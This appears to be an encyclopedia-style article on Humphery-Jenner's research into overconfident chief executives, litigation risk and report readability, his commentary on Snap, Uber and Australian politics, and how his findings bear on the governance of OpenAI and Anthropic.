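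The effect of Sarbanes-Oxley is clearer in this study than in the investment study, because this one directly tested whether the effect differed between companies that already had independent boards and committees and those that didn't. At companies without them, an overconfident chief executive added 2.4 percentage points to the annual risk of a lawsuit before the Act and only about 0.3 afterwards. At companies that already had them, the added risk changed little, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

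Overconfident chief executives may learn from being sued. Overconfidence predicted a company's first lawsuit but not a second, and the option-based measure of overconfidence fell after the first. But the sample contained fewer than 200 repeat cases, so it could easily miss a real effect on second lawsuits.

Boards seemed to change too, as companies sued under one chief executive were less likely to choose an overconfident successor. In the paper's raw comparison, about 30% of those hired after a lawsuit counted as overconfident, against 67% of the sample, though elsewhere the paper puts the overall share at about half. The raw comparison exaggerates the difference because new chief executives have had little time for their options to gain value. The result also held among those who stayed for at least five years, which is better evidence.

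Humphery-Jenner later examined lawsuits and pay together in *Incentive Contracting in the Shadow of Litigation Risk* (2025), which studies universal demand laws. These laws require shareholders who want to sue managers on the company's behalf to first ask the board to bring the case, and boards usually refuse. Because only some American states have such laws, researchers can compare companies that face different legal threats for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. When the threat is weaker, a board might use more incentive pay to discipline managers, or it might use less because options tempt managers to inflate the share price and lawsuits help deter them.

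### Lawsuits and unreadable reports

The threat of a lawsuit can also change the way honest companies write. In *Of fogs and bogs* (2024), Humphery-Jenner and four co-authors studied the annual reports that American companies filed between 2003 and 2013. One of their measures was the Fog index, which is 0.4 times the sum of the average sentence length and the percentage of words with three or more syllables. A report with 25-word sentences and 20% long words scores 0.4 × (25 + 20), or 18.

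According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Puzzling on purpose*, companies at high risk of litigation wrote reports that were 8.8% foggier than those of lower-risk companies in the same industry. If the 8.8% refers to the index itself, the example's score would rise to about 19.6, the same effect as adding four words to every sentence.

Some of this may be caution. In *Litigation is the real reason financial reports are becoming harder to read*, a newspaper version of the research, Humphery-Jenner (2019) explained that companies used more uncertain and legalistic words after being sued. A forecast that sales "may" grow is harder to prove false than one that they will. But a vague report also makes it harder for shareholders to show how much a particular statement cost them, so companies may also have an incentive to write unclearly to weaken shareholders' claims.

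Companies at high risk of lawsuits might write complicated reports because their businesses are complicated. A court ruling that changes the risk of lawsuits but not the businesses helps separate the two. The 1999 Silicon Graphics decision unexpectedly reduced litigation risk for some companies, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Bogging Down Investors*, found that those companies' reports became more readable, partly because they made fewer negative statements about the future, especially about risks. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019), in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found the same improvement after a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Silicon Graphics was also a Ninth Circuit case, so the two studies are less independent than they might appear.

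Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that companies at greater risk of being sued used more readable language, but they looked only at warnings about risk. American law protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, so a company that wants this protection has a reason to make its warnings clear, even if its lawyers make the rest of the report harder to read.

### How overconfident people get the job

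Banerjee, Dai, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* that boards appoint so many overconfident chief executives because they often mistake luck for skill. If ten executives each bet on a new market with a 20% chance of success, two will succeed on average and look like visionaries. Overconfident executives take more such bets, so they are more likely to be among the visible winners, especially if companies reward success more than they punish failure.

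The authors examined 3,188 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2011 and compared the internal candidates at each company with one another. Among four plausible candidates, one whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had about a 30% chance of getting the job, compared with 25% if the board chose at random. The effect was strongest where directors sat on several other boards or where takeover defences protected the company's managers.

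Boards can have good reason to promote overconfident managers. In *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (2008), Goel and Thakor built a model in which a board acting entirely in shareholders' interests still promotes overconfident managers more often. A risk-averse manager may turn down good projects, and some overconfidence corrects for that. Banerjee and colleagues emphasised this benefit in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014), an earlier draft of the appointment study, where they found that mature, low-risk companies gained in value and innovated more efficiently when they promoted confident executives. The argument that the appointments are careless therefore depends mostly on the effect being stronger at busy and entrenched boards.

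### What a board can do

In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfidence raises a company's value up to a point and then lowers it, and the board dismisses chief executives who are far too timid or far too sure of themselves. If a board tried to remove all overconfidence, the company would lose some of the willingness to take risks that new products require. According to the Sarbanes-Oxley study, burdensome constraints could also do more harm than good.

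Making a confident chief executive justify plans to people who are free to disagree seems to help. For example, a board could let the chief executive propose an ambitious factory, but ask independent directors to examine the sales forecast and fund construction only in stages. The chief executive can still pursue the idea, and the company finds out sooner if the idea is wrong. Granting more stock options is a poor substitute, since they reward success that the chief executive already expects.

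In *Managerial Duties and Managerial Biases*, Malmendier, Pezone and Zheng found that overconfident chief executives tend to hire overconfident chief financial officers, whose beliefs influence some financing decisions more than the chief executive's own. Directors who want an independent check on the numbers should probably help choose the chief financial officer. When they choose the next chief executive, they can also ask about each candidate's failed projects as well as the successful ones, though a director who sits on five other boards may not have time to do this.

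Nearly all of this evidence comes from large American companies, where lawsuits provide considerable outside discipline. Banerjee and colleagues cite a count of only 30 securities class actions against Australian listed companies between 1999 and 2010. Even if all 30 had been against the 500 largest companies, the risk to those companies would have been about 0.5% a year, compared with 4–5% in the American sample. Australian boards have therefore had much less reason to expect shareholder lawsuits to restrain an overconfident chief executive.

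## Public commentary and the record on OpenAI

### From papers to newspaper columns

Newspapers covered Humphery-Jenner's research before he began writing for them. The earliest item on UNSW's list of his media work is a Sydney Morning Herald story from April 2010 about his research with Powell on Australian takeovers. From 2012 he summarised his papers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a blog on company law and boards. His first article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, appeared in May 2016 and made a business case for legalising same-sex marriage in Australia.

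By the end of January 2020 he had written 24 articles for the site. Some explained his own findings, such as an October 2016 piece on how private equity funds help companies make takeovers abroad. Others had little to do with his research. The most widely reprinted, on what went wrong with the mobile game Pokémon Go, ran in 20 other outlets.

Humphery-Jenner's column on unreadable financial reports appeared about five years before a journal published the research behind it. He and his co-authors posted their study of lawsuits and annual reports as a preprint in 2019. According to UNSW, he summarised it on the CLS Blue Sky Blog on 5 December, The Conversation published his column four days later, and the Canberra Times reprinted it. The journal version followed in 2024.

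The preprint's title asked whether litigation risk makes reports less readable, but the column's headline called litigation "the real reason" they were becoming harder to read. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be his. Comparing companies with different risks of being sued can show that the threat makes reports less readable, but showing that it is the main cause of a long-term trend would also require ruling out other causes, such as new accounting rules and more complicated businesses.

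### Snapchat's shares without votes

In January 2017 Snap, the company behind Snapchat, was preparing an initial public offering (IPO) of shares that would apparently give ordinary investors no votes. Humphery-Jenner warned those investors against the plan in The Conversation.

Snap wanted a dual-class share structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others, often to keep founders in control. Australia allows this only in a few exceptional cases, but nearly 6% of the 1,500 largest listed American companies had such a structure, according to figures Humphery-Jenner cited. He gave the example of Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg owned about 15% of the shares and many of his carried ten votes each. If all his shares had carried ten votes and everyone else's had carried one, he would have held about 64% of the votes.

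Humphery-Jenner argued that dual-class shares protect managers more thoroughly than a takeover defence does. Founders with most of the votes can reject a takeover bid and ignore shareholders who complain about poor results. An investor in Snap who disliked the chief executive could do little except sell.

He wrote that academic studies had found dual-class companies made worse acquisitions and earned less from their cash and capital spending. He also cited a 2016 study by Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote. It found that companies with several share classes paid their chief executives more but generally had lower share returns and revenue growth. These findings are averages for companies that chose the structure, so they have the same selection problem as the research on takeover defences. Humphery-Jenner also gave individual examples, including Yelp,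 whose shares rose in 2016 around the time it ended its dual-class structure. These examples add little, and he had warned earlier in the article against arguing from hand-picked companies.

His own research complicates the case against Snap. Snap was an unprofitable technology company that investors struggled to value, the kind of company his 2014 study had found takeover defences might help. He accepted in the article that some technology companies could benefit from breathing room, but argued that dual-class shares also remove the pressure shareholders exert through their votes. That may be right, but the 2014 study measured takeover defences, so it can't show how much the votes are worth.

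Snapchat's history provided a good counterexample. Facebook offered $3 billion for the company in 2013, and by January 2017 it was expected to list at a value of about $25 billion. Fortune (2017) argued that if Snapchat had been listed with ordinary shares in 2013, its shareholders could have forced a sale and missed most of that gain. This probably overstates the danger, because an American board can usually hold off a bidder with a poison pill, at least until shareholders vote the directors out. The example also benefits from hindsight, since founders who refuse a good offer and then watch their company decline are easier to forget.

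Snap kept its plan, and CFA Institute (2017) described the company as the first to offer only non-voting shares at its IPO. Another article in Fortune (2017) put the two founders' combined share of the votes at nearly 89% and reported that 18 pension funds and other large investors had written to Snap to object.

Humphery-Jenner had predicted that without a change Snap's share price would "very likely suffer". Diligent, which sells software to boards, later reported in *What Can Be Learned from the Snap Inc. IPO?* that the price had fallen to 19% below the IPO price and 53% below its later peak. But those figures imply that the shares first rose about 72% above the IPO price (0.81 ÷ 0.47 = 1.72). Investors knew from the start that they would have no votes, so the IPO price should already have included a discount for that. The later fall is more likely to reflect news about the business. A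 proper test of the prediction would need an estimate of the price of the same shares with votes.

### Forcing out a chief executive

"Think twice before forcing change at the top of a company", an article by Humphery-Jenner published in the South China Morning Post in January 2018, seems to conflict with the Snapchat article, in which he wanted shareholders to be able to put pressure on managers. The two positions are compatible if the power to remove a chief executive is useful mainly as a threat, since dismissing one means severance pay, months of uncertainty and perhaps the loss of some of the company's best staff.

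In a hypothetical example, a dismissal costs a company $100 million, and the successor will either add $300 million to its value or add nothing. Shareholders gain $50 million on average if the chance of a good successor is 50%, but lose $25 million if it is 25%. A board that has already identified strong candidates is therefore in a much better position to dismiss someone. Succession was another of Humphery-Jenner's subjects, and UNSW lists BusinessThink articles on it from October 2017 and May 2020.

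The main objection to such caution is that many boards are already too cautious. Directors close to the chief executive tend to exaggerate the downsides of a change, and advice to think twice could give them another reason to wait.

### Uber's rules for shareholders

Uber's shares fell about 17.7% in their first two days of trading in May 2019. In BusinessThink's *Good governance may be Uber's saviour*, Humphery-Jenner attributed the fall mostly to doubts about whether the unprofitable company would ever make money. But he thought Uber's governance gave shareholders a better chance of improving its management than they had at many other technology companies.

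All Uber shares carried equal votes, and all directors faced election every year. The company had no poison pill. Humphery-Jenner thought it would have to wait until well after the IPO to adopt one, since investors might otherwise sue over a misleading prospectus. Uber also limited how many other boards its directors could join, and its chair was independent. He considered an independent chair helpful but not essential, because some companies, such as JPMorgan, had done well with one person as both chair and chief executive.

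He concluded that these rules could help Uber perform better but couldn't rescue a bad business model. But the evidence for such a checklist is disputed. Larcker and Tayan (2017) noted in *Governance Gone Wild*, an article about misconduct at Uber, that researchers agree surprisingly little about what makes governance good.

The Uber article also has fewer caveats than Humphery-Jenner's research. Uber was losing money and was presumably hard to value, so the exception he had mentioned when writing about Snap may have applied to it too. But he treated the absence of takeover defences simply as an advantage, so a reader could easily conclude that poison pills are bad for every company.

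Early share prices are poor evidence about governance, especially when investors are mostly trying to work out whether a company will ever be profitable. Snap's shares rose at first even though their buyers had no votes, while Uber's fell despite equal voting rights for all its shareholders.

### Tax, universities and federal politics

From 2023, Humphery-Jenner wrote much more about politics and public policy. UNSW lists 19 of his articles in The Spectator Australia, a conservative magazine, between April 2023 and January 2026, compared with four in The Conversation. Six more appeared in the Australian Financial Review.

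In several of the 2023 articles, Humphery-Jenner questioned the Indigenous Voice, a proposed advisory body to parliament that voters rejected that October. In later articles he opposed higher taxes on retirement savings, capital gains and inheritances, and often criticised Anthony Albanese's Labor government. He also argued that universities should operate as businesses and defended the pay of the vice-chancellors who run them.

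He had already written about politics in 2016 and 2017, when he supported same-sex marriage, defended a law against racially offensive speech and criticised Donald Trump's immigration ban. Some of the later commentary accompanied academic work. In January 2024, for example, he criticised a proposed change to the rules on who counts as a "sophisticated investor", and UNSW lists a preprint from the same year on tests of that kind. UNSW also lists his submissions on university governance and capital gains tax.

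In a 2025 article for The Conversation, Humphery-Jenner wrote that the Australian share market was shrinking and that a plan to persuade more companies to list didn't go far enough. That concern complicates his position on dual-class shares. In the Snapchat article, he noted that Atlassian, an Australian software company, had listed in New York with a dual-class structure, and that Alibaba had listed in the United States partly to obtain one. Australia's restrictions on these structures protect investors in companies listed in Sydney, but they may also lead some founders to list elsewhere.

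### His remarks on AI

Humphery-Jenner discussed AI in a February 2017 Professional Planner article on financial advice, *Understand which answers AI can’t provide*. He expected AI to help build portfolios by searching large amounts of data for links between companies, such as a shared investment theme, while human advisers interpreted the results and checked that they suited the client. He thought property would be harder for AI, because valuing it requires observations that aren't in established databases.

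That last point is partly out of date. AI systems can now use documents and photographs as well as tables of numbers, but they still can't use information nobody has recorded, such as a smell of damp in the hallway.

Humphery-Jenner doesn't appear to have published anything on OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, or its rival Anthropic. The two articles on Altman's dismissal that The Conversation published in November 2023 were by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW, and Joanne Gray, a lecturer in digital cultures at the University of Sydney.

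### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Walsh explained in *Who is OpenAI's Sam Altman* that the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and that investors could earn at most 100 times their stake. The board consisted of Altman, two colleagues and three outsiders. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on it.

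On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the decision, and Microsoft learned of it moments before the public did. More than 90% of employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The directors gave few details at the time. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

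In *Should OpenAI's board have fired Sam Altman?*, Gray (2023) welcomed the board's power to act but took no position on whether its decision was right. She contrasted OpenAI with Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose founders kept control through shares with ten votes each. Humphery-Jenner had criticised such shares for harming investors, while Gray was concerned about the public, because technology companies can change whole societies with little accountability.

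OpenAI has since restructured its business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Such a company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), as of November 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of an AI model, although the chief executive or a delegate first decides whether the model is safe enough.

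The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special "Class N" share, not from its 26% stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026) pointed out that the Foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and still control the board. Both belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, and they wanted the American securities regulator to delay the company's planned IPO, or put conditions on it, until the company disclosed such risks more fully.

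Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026, divides control differently. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to decide who fills three of the seven board seats. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can appoint and remove the other four directors.

### Applying the research to OpenAI

Humphery-Jenner hasn't applied his findings to OpenAI, so the comparisons here are inferences from his studies, not his own views. His studies of boards and takeovers mainly concern listed companies owned by shareholders, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 had a duty to pursue a charitable mission.

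The Sarbanes-Oxley research on independent oversight of confident chief executives probably applies best to OpenAI. Directors need accurate information whether they are protecting a mission or a share price, and if Toner is right, OpenAI's directors didn't always get it. But the research can't establish whether Altman was overconfident, because its main measure depends on vested stock options and Gray noted that Altman had no equity in the for-profit subsidiary.

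The usual measure of entrenchment, a count of takeover defences, would have been misleading for OpenAI in 2023. Altman looked easy to remove because he had no special shares and a majority of the six-person board could dismiss him, but the staff's threat to leave helped bring him back within days. The count leaves out this kind of protection, which matters most at companies that depend on a few highly skilled people. An AI company that loses its researchers may have much less left to sell, whereas a mining company still owns its mine if all its managers resign.

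Abnormal returns would also be hard to interpret, because they can show what a decision costs investors but not whether the public benefits. Suppose OpenAI lists at a value of $1 trillion, the safety committee blocks a new model, and the shares fall by 5%. By the standards of the takeover studies, the decision cost shareholders $50 billion. But the Foundation has a duty to put its mission first, so the committee may still have made the right decision.

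The Foundation's 26% stake would lose about $13 billion in that example, which gives it a strong reason not to intervene. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thought the possible profits could dazzle them. However, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

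Humphery-Jenner's work on entrenched managers also raises the question of who could remove the Foundation's directors if they performed badly. Even a bidder who bought all of OpenAI's ordinary shares couldn't choose its board. Snap's founders were also hard to remove, but they could use their control to enrich themselves, while the Foundation is a charity and must use its money for its mission. That reduces the risk of self-dealing, though directors can still be careless or too trusting. California's attorney general can enforce the conditions attached to the restructuring, but has many other duties and no money at stake.

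There are too few similar companies to show how often such arrangements fail. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three for-profit companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which has accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing Ben & Jerry's chief executive over the brand's political activism.

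Anthropic more closely resembles the companies Humphery-Jenner criticised in 2017, because its founders control most shareholder votes. But the evidence on dual-class companies applies only partly to Anthropic. Founders with most of the votes can normally choose the whole board, while Anthropic's can choose only three of seven directors.

His 2014 study offers some support for protecting both companies from takeovers, because investors find AI companies hard to value. But it didn't examine companies where a charity or trust could overrule the shareholders.
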